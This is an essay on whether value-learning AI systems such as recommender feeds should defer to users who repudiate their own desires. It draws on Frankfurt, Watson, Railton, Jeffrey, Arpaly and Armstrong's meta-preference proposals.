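# Whether value learners should defer when users repudiate their own desires

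## What it means to repudiate a desire, and why a value learner must interpret it

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from her behaviour, statements or feedback, and then acts on what it infers. The most familiar examples are the recommendation systems behind video and social media feeds. Such systems have difficulty when someone acts on a desire that she also rejects. The standard example in philosophy is the unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a craving she wishes she did not have. She repudiates, or disendorses, the craving when she says, after reflection, that she does not want to have it or does not want it to move her to act. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much weight a system should give such a statement when deciding what to do for the person who made it, partly because it is unclear what the statement means.

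The problem also arises in cases that don't involve drugs. A woman watches short videos on her phone for two hours every night, but says, "I wish I didn't want this." For a feed built to give her what she wants, her viewing and her statement are conflicting evidence.

### Her viewing and her words

Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Every night the woman could have slept, read a novel or telephoned her sister, and every night she watched videos, so she ranks the videos at least as high as the rest. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under that strict definition, her sentence has nothing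 to correct, because her choices alone determine what she prefers.

Commercial feeds work similarly. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified version of the formula a platform uses to score each item. It gives weight 1 to the probability that the user will like the item, 3 to the probability of a comment, 10 to the probability of a share and 4 to the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. The formula has no term for what the user wishes she enjoyed. If she watches short videos for two hours a night, her expected viewing time for them rises and the platform shows her more.

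Brown objects that the same behaviour fits too many states of mind. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may like videos of that kind. Or she may have no preference between it and the one she skipped, think it a waste of time and want the kind she skipped, or think both are a waste and want something else. She may have hate-watched it, or looked up because her spouse was talking. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from her actions alone. Brown's own example is a smoker. An observer who sees her light a cigarette cannot tell whether she is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack.

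*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this ambiguity by splitting a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. After each video, the forward-looking part wants to continue with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the video appeals to the impulsive part, and the user watches the next one whether or not the forward-looking part has had enough. If *p* is zero, a longer session means a happier user, because only a higher *q* could have lengthened it. If *p* is above zero, a two-hour session can come from a high *q* or a high *p*, and the platform cannot tell which from the length alone. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so greed is not what makes it misread long sessions. They compare it to a host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it out of kindness,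 when the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away.

Suppose the learner ignores the viewing and listens to her words. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Taken literally, hers is that the videos should go. But people are not especially good at putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given only the past choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices. One given only the written instructions predicted 71%, and an agent given just two past choices did as well. When participants picked which of the two agents should act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

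Ellis and Huang's experiment does not show that the woman's viewing deserves more trust than her sentence. They scored both agents on later choices, which is reasonable for lotteries but would favor her viewing from the start. A model trained on her past evenings will predict tomorrow's two hours very well, but her complaint is that those two hours are a poor guide to what she wants. When choices and instructions pointed to different predictions in the experiment, the participants' data did not settle which source to believe. Anthropic's Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT to follow the instructions, a difference that Ellis and Huang think fits the way the two companies train their models.

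The usual assumption of rationality does not settle what she wants either. Many learning methods assume that people are rational, or "noisily" rational, meaning that they mostly choose what is better for them and make occasional random errors. Random error could explain one late night but not easily every night, so the learner concludes that she wants the videos. That conclusion depends on the assumption, because she would behave exactly the same way if she did not want them and reliably failed to stop. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises their result as showing that, without normative assumptions, observation cannot reveal both how rational an agent is and what it prefers.

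A user's statement that she repudiates a desire helps a value learner only if the learner already has assumptions about why people say such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to take an answer to a question about preference: as one more piece of behaviour, on a par with a tap on the screen, or as an introspective report from the one person with privileged access to her own mind. The learner therefore needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely each act or statement is given what the person really values. The size of any update depends on this model.

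### Frankfurt's addicts

The terms for describing the woman's position come from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Lecture notes from Pomona College set out its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke or watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire or, as in the woman's case, to lack one. Frankfurt uses "the will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

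The paper's example of a doctor shows why the last definition is needed. The doctor treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he does not want to take the drug. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to have a desire, but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The wanton addict has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he may also have conflicting desires about the drug, but he has no preference about which prevails.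 Frankfurt counts animals, young children and some adults as wantons. Wantons may still reason well about how to get what they want.

All three addicts buy the drug, so a learner that sees only purchases would build the same profile for each. Similarly, if the woman meant what she said, she differs from two other viewers who might have the same viewing history: one who loves her evening videos and would hate to lose the taste for them, and one who has never thought about it.

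Frankfurt was explaining what a person is and what free will is. Whether others should serve a desire that its owner disowns is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether the owner's second-order desires should settle it.

### Five things she might mean

Taken literally, "I wish I didn't want this" means the user wants to be rid of the desire. She would like to reach eleven o'clock and feel no urge to watch. If that is what she means, a timer does little for her, since it leaves the desire in place and adds frustration. The feed would have to show her fewer of the clips that sustain the desire, and it would succeed if she lost interest over some weeks.

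She may mean only that she does not want to act on the desire. That is a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense, and she can have it without minding that she feels the desire. In that case, a timer or a feed that stops autoplaying clips after a set hour is the right response, and the clips themselves need not change.

Regretting a desire's costs can sound the same as repudiating the desire. Suppose she enjoys the videos but resents the lost sleep. If she had the next morning free, she wouldn't complain, because she doesn't object to the desire itself. She needs to start watching earlier or stop sooner, and a feed that replaced the clips with documentaries would leave her just as tired and less amused.

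Her sentence could also be a moral judgment of herself, that a serious person would not spend her evenings this way. Such a judgment sometimes comes with a real wish to change, as in Franklin and colleagues' example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and want not to have them. But people also judge a habit to be beneath them and contentedly continue it, and Frankfurt noted that a second-order volition need not express a moral stance. This reading gives the feed the least guidance. The feed might offer her things she respects more, but there is little reason to remove the clips until she says whether she means to live up to the standard.

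She may also have said it because of who was listening. Perhaps her sister had just been complaining about people and their phones. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, observes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. If she was only being polite, the feed should stay as it is.

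A follow-up question would separate some of these, such as whether she would still mind if she had slept well, or whether she would rather have a lock on the app or a different taste in videos. Brown argues that a recommender designed to respect people's second-order desires could hardly avoid asking people about them directly. But her answers would also be statements to interpret, and she may have the same reasons to please the listener when she gives them.

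### Three views of what to do with the sentence

On the decisive view, a user's reflective repudiation of a desire settles that a system should not serve it. The view is attractive because the woman has examined and ranked her own motives, which nobody else is in a position to do for her, and a feed that keeps serving the desire she rejects works against her. Brown comes close to this view in holding that our second-order desires constitute who "we really are", even when they fail to govern what we do. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from "considered" ones, the choices a person would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking part's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences, though they adopt this as a modelling perspective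 and do not argue for it.

On the evidence view, the value learner weighs the repudiation along with the woman's choices, her reported experience and other signs. Franklin and colleagues think that any account of serving people's interests needs meta-preferences, the AI literature's term for preferences about one's own preferences or how they form. But they add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. They also point out that people can feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, where cool reflection is absent. The philosopher Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, mentions that a desire can also be truly someone's own because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. If the woman and her sister laugh about the clips every weekend, one remark does not obviously make her desire to watch them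 any less her own.

Those who hold the noise view think that mood, setting and stigma shape repudiations so heavily that a learner must discount or correct them. A user who watches videos for two hours every night gives up that time to do so, whereas repudiating the desire takes her no effort, and she may have done it only once, when she was tired and faintly ashamed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists standard worries about asking people what they prefer, including inaccurate reporting and the influence of wording. Much of this applies to choices as well. Tiredness and autoplay affect what she watches, and *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) reports that users of platforms such as YouTube describe being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of content that they themselves consider mediocre. Doubts about what she says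 therefore don't justify relying on what she watches instead.

### Authority, reliability and permission

These views partly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. One question is whether the system still has reason to satisfy a desire that the user has really repudiated (authority). Another is whether a particular statement shows a real repudiation (reliability). A third is what the system may then do in response (permission).

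One person can hold both the decisive view, which is about authority, and the noise view, which is about reliability. This person might think that a settled repudiation would decide the matter, but that hardly anything people say about their phones at midnight is a settled repudiation. She would leave the woman's feed alone, and so would someone who thinks that second-order desires have no special standing. But if the woman repeated her sentence every morning for a year, calmly and to different people, the first person would change her mind about the feed, while the second would have no reason to.

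The evidence view covers both questions, and its defenders do not always say which they mean. A learner may weigh what the woman says against what she watches because it is unsure whether she really rejects the desire, and more data could in principle remove that doubt. Franklin and colleagues make a different claim in their footnote. They say that a real meta-preference can be too weak to prevail over a strong desire, and no amount of data about the woman's sincerity would settle whether hers is too weak.

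It is also harder to judge whether the sentence is reliable if the woman had no settled attitude for it to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new contexts and instead form them by reflecting. Brown imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in it. A feed that asks the woman whether she is happy with her evenings may similarly help create the repudiation it then records, though that need not make the repudiation false.

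This is one reason to treat permission separately. Even if her repudiation is real and has full authority, it does not follow that the feed may show fewer of the clips and try to change her tastes without telling her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what one wants from preferences about how one comes to want it, and a person can welcome a change while objecting to the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paternalism is hard to avoid when someone else decides which of a person's preferences count towards her welfare. But even if her sincerity is very doubtful, the feed may still offer her a bedtime switch, because she can easily ignore it.

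*It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on theories of free will like Frankfurt's, notes that an agent at odds with herself might also resolve the conflict by revising her second-order volition to fit the desire, and that this could be sensible. The woman might decide that two hours of silliness after a hard day is fine. But a feed could also bring her to that opinion by showing her, night after night, cheerful people who say that scrolling is harmless. Her viewing and her words would then agree, so the feed would fully meet a standard of satisfying expressed preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that such a standard cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they come to want.

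## Philosophical arguments over whether repudiation strips a desire of its claim

Suppose the woman who wishes she didn't want her nightly videos has thought about it and means exactly what she says. Her statement is then reliable, but it remains an open question whether her desire to watch still gives anyone a reason to show her the videos.

A desire can be outweighed by other considerations and still have a claim. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) contrasts two men who give up sex. One decides that a life of abstinence will fulfil him most. He still grants his desire a claim, because he weighs the value of sex when he decides and regards giving it up as a loss, though perhaps a small one. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He denies that they have any claim, since he sees no reason whatever to act on them, and so in his own view he loses nothing by abstaining.

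On the decisive view, a repudiated desire is like the estranged man's, so the woman's feed has no reason to show her the videos, even when she has nothing better to do. If her desire is more like the celibate's, the feed should probably show her fewer videos, but removing them all would deprive her of something.

### The case for authority

The argument that repudiation is decisive starts from Frankfurt's idea that people take sides among their own desires. The unwilling addict's craving may be his strongest desire, but that doesn't make it more truly his. He identifies with his desire to refrain by endorsing it, and treats the craving as an outside force.

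Frankfurt was writing about freedom, so his account alone doesn't imply anything about what other people should do for the addict. The argument needs a further premise, that helping a person means helping her get what she identifies with or values, even if a different desire moves her more strongly. Given that premise, a friend has no more reason to satisfy the addict's craving than to help a stranger who is pushing the addict down the street.

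*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) might support the premise. The philosopher David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions (roughly, when we imagine it as fully and vividly as we can). For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. He rejects the view that valuing something means believing it is good. He also distinguishes valuing from plain desire, because an addict may desire his high and hate himself for it. The addict does not desire sobriety, but he desires to desire it, so he values sobriety.

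Lewis's definition doesn't lead directly to the decisive view. Most people who want a sandwich have no desires about that desire, so by the definition they don't value the sandwich. Nobody concludes from this that a waiter has no reason to bring it. If repudiation cancels a desire's claim, it must be because the person wants to be without the desire, not merely because they haven't endorsed it.

People also want to have some desires because they are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself want the useless accessories his dealer sells, because wanting them will help him sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers how he came to want them and chooses not to act on the desire. Millgram used the example to argue that a desire adopted at will is not genuine. The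 example also shows that the salesman could desire to desire the accessories without valuing them, so Lewis's account works only for desires that a person wants for their own sake. Repudiations need the same restriction, because a man who wishes he didn't want to play the piano, only because his neighbours complain, has not stopped valuing music.

Peter Railton's paper "Facts and Values" (1986) connects second-order desires more directly to a person's good, which consists in what she "would want [herself] to want" if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's best-known example, from another paper of the same year, is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear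 fluids instead.

Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser account, because it treats the informed version of a person as an adviser to the actual one. The adviser's judgment is final, but the person who repudiates a desire is the ordinary, partly informed one. The woman may reject her taste for videos because she thinks they are ruining her concentration. If they aren't, a better-informed version of her might be glad that she enjoys them. Her repudiation would then be misleading evidence of what the informed version would want. Railton's account therefore fits the evidence view at least as well as the decisive view.

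The adviser also might not give a single answer. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could fully appreciate all the lives open to her and compare them from a single standpoint, because knowing what one life is like can change how another appears. A woman might find the videos unbearable after vividly experiencing ten years without screens, but comforting after vividly experiencing ten years of lonely evenings.

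### Watson's objection and the regress

Watson objected that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so bringing them into a conflict would only "increase the number of contenders". The woman wants to watch, she wants to sleep, and she wants the desire to watch not to move her. On his view, the third desire doesn't outrank the others just because it is about one of them.

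Reflection can lead a person to reject a second-order desire. In 1980, A. C. W. Bethel described a person who desires things like Porsches and also desires to be rid of such desires. He may conclude that he should give up the second-order desire because it is spoiling his fun. He could not sensibly conclude this if second-order desires always settled the matter.

Frankfurt might reply that a second-order desire has authority when the person endorses it too. But that endorsement is a third-order desire, which needs a fourth-order desire to give it authority, and so on. Human minds don't contain infinitely many levels of desire, so the series has to stop at a topmost desire that the person does not endorse. She is a wanton with respect to that desire, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict is with respect to his craving. Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies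 decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment carries through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Watson thought this unhelpful because Frankfurt gives no reason why a desire should have authority just because the person stops asking at that point.

In Watson's own account, the authority lies in judgment. He contrasts David Hume's view, in which we use reason only to work out how to get what we want, with Plato's, in which we also use it to judge what is good, and that judgment moves us to act. Watson agrees with Plato at least that valuing something involves thinking it good, while wanting it need not. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that his other concerns outweigh.

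This stops the regress, because a judgment that something is worthwhile needs good reasons rather than a further desire. But a judgment can be wrong, so authority now depends on something the person doesn't settle merely by making up her mind.

Watson also allows that a desire can give its owner a reason to act even when she sees nothing good in its object, because leaving it unsatisfied may cause suffering or interfere with her other aims. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. Watson mentions tranquillisers and cold showers as others. A smoker who has disowned her craving therefore still has a reason to relieve it, but a nicotine patch would do that as well as a cigarette. If the woman's desire makes her restless at ten o'clock, her restlessness is no particular reason for the feed to show her a video when a walk would relieve it as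 well.

Watson notes that even the man who thinks his sexual desires are evil would seem to have to admit that indulging them would be pleasant, "and surely that is something". But Watson also doubts this, since anxiety may spoil the pleasure, and whether pleasure is good may depend on what one takes pleasure in. Philosophers who think pleasure is good in itself will not share the second doubt. For them, a repudiated desire keeps whatever claim its pleasure gives it, and the amount of pleasure doesn't depend on whether the person approves of the desire.

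A desire also does not lose its claim merely because it did not come from a judgment. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. People would not regard a good dinner as part of a good life if they never felt hungry. The woman did not reason her way to an interest in videos of dogs on skateboards, but that does not count against the interest.

### Frankfurt's reply from wholeheartedness

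Frankfurt returned to the regress in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compares reflecting on one's desires with checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures several times and got the same total can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. A person can likewise commit herself to a desire without reviewing that commitment at ever higher levels, because she expects that no review would change her mind. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt describes this end point as satisfaction, which he defines as having no active interest in changing how things stand. A wholehearted person may still feel a craving she rejects, but she has no doubt about rejecting it.

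This does stop the regress. Satisfaction is the absence of a tendency to reconsider, so it isn't one more desire in need of endorsement.

Wholeheartedness does less to explain where the authority of a repudiation comes from. When repeated checks of a sum agree, the usual explanation is that the total is correct. Repeated reflection on a desire, however, may produce the same answer because the person is stubborn or has heard only one side. Michael Bratman objected to Frankfurt's theory in the 1990s, arguing that a person might have no inclination to reconsider because she is depressed. Indoctrination can also leave someone at peace with her rejection of a desire. Wholeheartedness establishes where she stands, which a passing remark does not, but other people may still ask whether her stance gives them a reason to discount the desire.

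Bratman's answer is that certain policies have this authority. A person can adopt a policy about which of her desires to count as reasons when she decides what to do. The woman might resolve to stop counting "I feel like watching" as a reason to watch. If she keeps to this, the policy shapes her evenings, her plans for the next day and what she promises other people, and it helps make her a single agent over time, even as her moods change. A feed that keeps tempting her then interferes with a policy she lives by. This seems a better reason for others to respect her repudiation than the fact that it is about a desire. On this view, many sincere repudiations lack that authority, since people often regret a habit for years without adopting any policy about it.

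### Preferences among preferences

The arguments so far assume that a reasonable person can be in the unwilling addict's position. Decision theorists have asked whether this is possible, and the answer depends on what a preference about preferences is.

Richard Jeffrey gave the standard model in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). In his decision theory, people rank propositions by how much they would welcome each being true. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining". A smoker can therefore rank smoking above abstaining, and also rank *preferring to abstain* above *preferring to smoke*. Jeffrey saw no contradiction in this, since the two rankings compare different propositions.

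Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in the journal *Noûs* in 2018 that the model fails. He concludes that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. An unwilling addict like the one Jeffrey describes would then be less than minimally rational, which seems wrong to say of someone who merely has a craving and dislikes it.

A simplified argument, which is not Pérez Carballo's own formulation, shows how one might arrive at such a conclusion. It makes three assumptions:

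1. A person will act on whichever preferences she has.
2. She judges possible preferences only by the acts they would lead her to perform.
3. She judges those acts by her present preferences.

Let *a* be the act she currently ranks highest, and let *b* be the act she would choose if she had some other preferences. By her present ranking, *a* is at least as good as *b*. So her present preferences lead to at least as good a result as any others would, and she can have no reason to want different ones. A preference for reading would lead the woman to read, which she currently ranks below watching, so she should be content with the preference she has.

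A defender of Jeffrey should reject the second assumption. People care about what they want, and not only about what their wants make them do. Suppose the woman gives the following values to four possible evenings:

| | She watches videos | She reads a novel |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants the videos** | 6 | 4 |
| **She doesn't want the videos** | 2 | 9 |

Tonight she wants to watch the videos. Watching is worth 6 to her, and reading is worth only 4 because she would be distracted and restless. But she would much rather be someone who reads without wanting to watch, which is worth 9. So she prefers watching to reading, and she also prefers not to have that preference. Jeffrey's theory adds a complication, because reading might be a sign that the craving has gone. If she is certain that she would want the videos on any evening she watched them, she will rank watching higher as long as she is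 more than 60% confident that she would still want them on an evening she read. At exactly 60%, reading is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, the same as watching.

Her preferences are therefore coherent, but it is less clear that they amount to a repudiation. A woman with a headache would rather take an aspirin than not, and would also rather be someone who had no use for it. The second preference is about her circumstances, which happen to include the first. She does not disown her desire for the aspirin, and someone who brought her one would be doing her a favour. The four evenings can be read the same way: given that she has the craving, she is glad of the videos. Rejecting the second assumption saves Jeffrey's model from contradiction, but the model still leaves out the alienation that made the unwilling addict interesting.

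The table also shows that a second-order preference can imply little about what to do tonight. The woman's preference gives her a good reason to weaken her taste for the videos, for example by unfollowing accounts. But if she still has the craving at ten o'clock, watching is the better option according to the table. A feed that followed the table would show her the videos while helping her lose interest in them. On the decisive view that would be a mistake, so a defender of that view needs more than a second-order preference to support it.

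Pérez Carballo ends by looking for other ways to understand the addict. Two views already discussed offer alternatives. Watson would say that the addict's conflict is between what he prefers and what he judges good, which requires no second-order preference. Or the addict may have two rankings, neither of which is about the other, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a forward-looking part. Both descriptions avoid the problem of irrationality. But a model with two rankings doesn't by itself determine which one other people should serve, and calling one of them the person's "actual" preferences assumes an answer without defending it.

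Economists who want to observe second-order preferences need another definition. *Preference over preferences*, an economics working paper, interprets a preference for preferring *x* to *y* as a preference for behaving as if one preferred *x* to *y*. Someone who has it values the act of willingly giving up *y* for *x*. If a lock on her phone forces the woman to read, she gives up the videos, but not willingly, so this second-order preference remains unsatisfied. The definition fits wishes about conduct better than wishes about taste. One of the paper's own examples is a person who wishes she enjoyed coffee more than alcohol, and she would presumably want more than to behave as if she did.

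### Huckleberry Finn

These arguments leave open whether the desire a person endorses is better than the one she rejects. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slaveholding society and believes he is wronging Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways give him the chance, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards condemns himself as too weak to do right.

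In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that Huck deserves credit for saving Jim. His concern for Jim is deeply rooted in his other beliefs and desires, so it expresses more of who he is than the principles he recites against it. Theories that identify a person with the desires she endorses imply instead that Huck's better self lost and a stray impulse saved Jim. In later work, Arpaly adds that Huck is responding to good reasons without recognising them as such. His time on the raft has taught him that Jim is a person with hopes and fears like his own, and this is why he can't betray him.

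The example depends on that description of Huck's motives. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, described it as a conflict between conscience and sympathy, and treated sympathy as a feeling Huck could not defend with reasons. If Huck merely had a soft heart, his story shows only that repudiated impulses are sometimes right by luck. If he was responding to Jim's humanity, his rejected desire reflected an insight missing from his considered judgment, and an adviser who helped him suppress it would have made him worse by any standard he could have defended with full information.

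A defender of the decisive view can object that Huck should protect Jim because Jim has a claim to freedom, whichever of Huck's desires is really his own. Someone could accept this and still hold that, when only a person's own life is at stake, her repudiation of a desire determines what serves her interests.

Another of Arpaly's examples, from 2000, answers this objection. Emily has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless and sad, and increasingly wants to leave. She regards this as weakness. In fact the work doesn't suit her talents or temperament, and her feelings are responding to many small signs of this that she has never put together in an argument. When she gives in and leaves, she acts against her own best judgment, but Arpaly thinks she acts rationally. A friend who deferred to Emily's repudiation of her desire to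 leave would have helped her stay in a career that made her miserable.

The examples of Huck and Emily count against Watson's view as much as Frankfurt's, because both characters judge the desire they reject to be wrong. Watson modified his position in a 1987 paper. He argued that a person may knowingly do something she doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, and still fully embrace doing it.

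The psychologist Keith Stanovich has expressed a related worry with Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea. They can replace some planks while standing on others, but the planks they stand on may be rotten. A person who criticises her desires has to rely on her other attitudes, and nothing in Frankfurt's theory prevents those from being harmful ones that she picked up from the people around her. In this way, stigma can lead people to sincerely repudiate their desires.

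These examples refute the claim that a sincere repudiation always settles the matter. They don't show that rejected desires are usually wise, or how often deferring to a repudiation would be a mistake. Twain and Arpaly wrote their stories so that the reader can see what Huck and Emily can't, but an outsider usually cannot tell whether a student who wants to quit is responding to a bad fit or has simply had a bad month.

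### Wanting not to want, or thinking one ought not to

Another problem is that Huck may not have a second-order desire at all. He thinks he ought to want to turn Jim in, but he may not want to have that desire. The woman's sentence may likewise express only a belief about what she ought to want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common way to distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is at fault if it doesn't, while a desire is directed at making the world fit it. If the woman has a real second-order desire, we would expect her to be drawn towards ways of losing her taste for the videos, and disappointed when they fail. If she only believes that she shouldn't like them, she might not much mind still liking them a month later. The test is imperfect, because someone who really wants to change may have given up trying,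 and someone who only believes she should may try out of duty.

People also have social reasons to say they repudiate a desire. A commenter in the forum thread *You’re allowed to say “X is the action I would want to take, but I wouldn’t be able to”* argues that smokers have an interest in presenting smoking as something they can't control, because others judge a helpless addict less harshly than someone who says she likes smoking. The commenter is describing contemporary culture and gives no data. If the claim is right, some people who sound like Frankfurt's unwilling addict are fairly content to smoke.

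The theory of authority determines how much it matters that a repudiation is only a belief. For Lewis it matters a lot, since he distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is good. The woman who merely believes that she should dislike the videos hasn't stopped valuing them in his sense, if she ever did value them. For Watson, judgments about what is worthwhile are what have authority, so the belief may count for more than a wish would. But the judgment has to be her own. A person who says that she ought not to want something may only be reporting what her family or her doctor thinks, just as an atheist can say what one ought not to eat during Lent.

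If the repudiation is a belief, it can be false, and other people can check it. Someone who rejects her desire to nap in the afternoon because she thinks napping is lazy has made a claim about napping. The sensible response is to ask whether she is right, and perhaps to tell her what a rest does for her. If she is wrong, anyone who defers to her without asking treats her mistake about naps as a fact about who she is.

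### What argument can settle

The philosophical arguments rule out some positions, including the decisive view in its simplest form. A desire doesn't lose its claim merely because its owner has another desire about it. Defenders of the view have responded by adding conditions: that the person be wholehearted in rejecting the desire, that she live by a policy of discounting it, that she judge its object worthless, or that she would still reject it if she were fully informed. With enough of these conditions, the view becomes quite plausible. If the woman knows what the videos do to her, sees nothing good in them, and has lived for years on the principle that the urge to watch doesn't count, there seems to be no reason to serve the urge apart from her momentary relief and whatever pleasure she gets.

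The same arguments are also reasons not to ignore repudiations. Watson's estranged man could exist, and a theory that counted his desire at full strength would misdescribe what he loses by abstaining. Even Arpaly's Emily needs someone to take her judgment seriously enough to ask what led her to it.

But the woman's sentence alone doesn't establish any of the conditions that make the decisive view plausible. Philosophers can stipulate that their addict is wholehearted and well informed, but a value learner has to find out whether the woman would say the same thing next month, whether what she believes about the videos is true, and whether she would miss them if they were gone. Even if a hedonist and a follower of Frankfurt knew everything about her evenings, they could still disagree about whether an hour of pleasure that she wholeheartedly rejects is worth anything to her.

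## Proposals to build meta-preferences into value learning

Anyone who programs a value learner has to choose a rule for how it treats desires that users repudiate, whether or not philosophers agree on one. Since about 2016, AI researchers have proposed several such rules, mostly for handling meta-preferences.

### Armstrong's first rule

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, models a person's reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for her, as her revealed preferences plus a bias term. Her higher-order preferences determine the bias term, so a habit counts as a bias only if she agrees that it is one. The learner attributes the woman's nightly viewing of short videos to bias, and corrects for it, if she disowns her desire to watch them. If she has never objected to her viewing, the learner treats it as showing what she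 wants, as it would the drug-taking of Frankfurt's willing addict.

A person's endorsement also helps the learner reject bad explanations of their behaviour. Real behaviour is too erratic to fit a sensible reward function exactly, so a learner that requires a perfect fit might infer that a smoker values cigarettes more when Venus is in a certain position. The smoker can correct this by telling the learner that the position of Venus is irrelevant.

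When preferences of different orders conflict, the higher one takes precedence. Armstrong illustrates the levels with desserts. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people have a second-order preference against letting an option they reject sway their choice. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake is swayed in this way, since she would leave that slice if it were the largest. If she thinks politeness justifies an exception, that third-order preference restores her original choice.

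This rule is the decisive view, except that a still higher preference can reverse a repudiation. Emily, the chemistry student in Arpaly's example, condemns her wish to leave her programme and has no higher preference that reverses this, so the learner would help her to stay. Armstrong assumed that higher-order preferences take precedence, without claiming that they deserve to. He thought one might want to weigh a wish to stop procrastinating against the resulting loss of imagination, but made the assumption because it wasn't clear to him how the weighing would work.

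He also worried about how the learner would discover what a person endorses. To keep it from manipulating her, he suggested that it estimate her past reward function using only data it cannot influence, such as her behaviour over the past year. But a year of behaviour shows only some of her meta-preferences. To learn the rest, the system would have to work out what she would have endorsed if someone had asked her, and its choice of question could influence the answer.

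### Weights instead of ranks

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed a way to do the weighing. The learner combines many of a person's small comparisons, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor, into a utility function that ranks all outcomes on a single scale. It looks for these comparisons in her mental models, because it cannot tell her preferences from her mistakes by her behaviour alone. Each comparison has a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it, and her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

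A weak meta-preference therefore need not overrule a strong desire. Armstrong contrasts strong desires, such as love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy, with a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim would survive under this rule if it was stronger than the principles he recites against it. Armstrong also co-wrote Franklin and colleagues' paper, whose footnote takes the same position.

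In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot cares which bin each object goes into and, less strongly, what happens to objects on the conveyor belt. It also has a meta-preference that only its preferences about bins should matter. Armstrong subtracts the weight of this meta-preference, *m*, from the weight *w* of each preference it opposes. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the new weight is max(0, *w* − *m*). The meta-preference outweighs both of the robot's preferences about the belt, so they disappear from its utility function.

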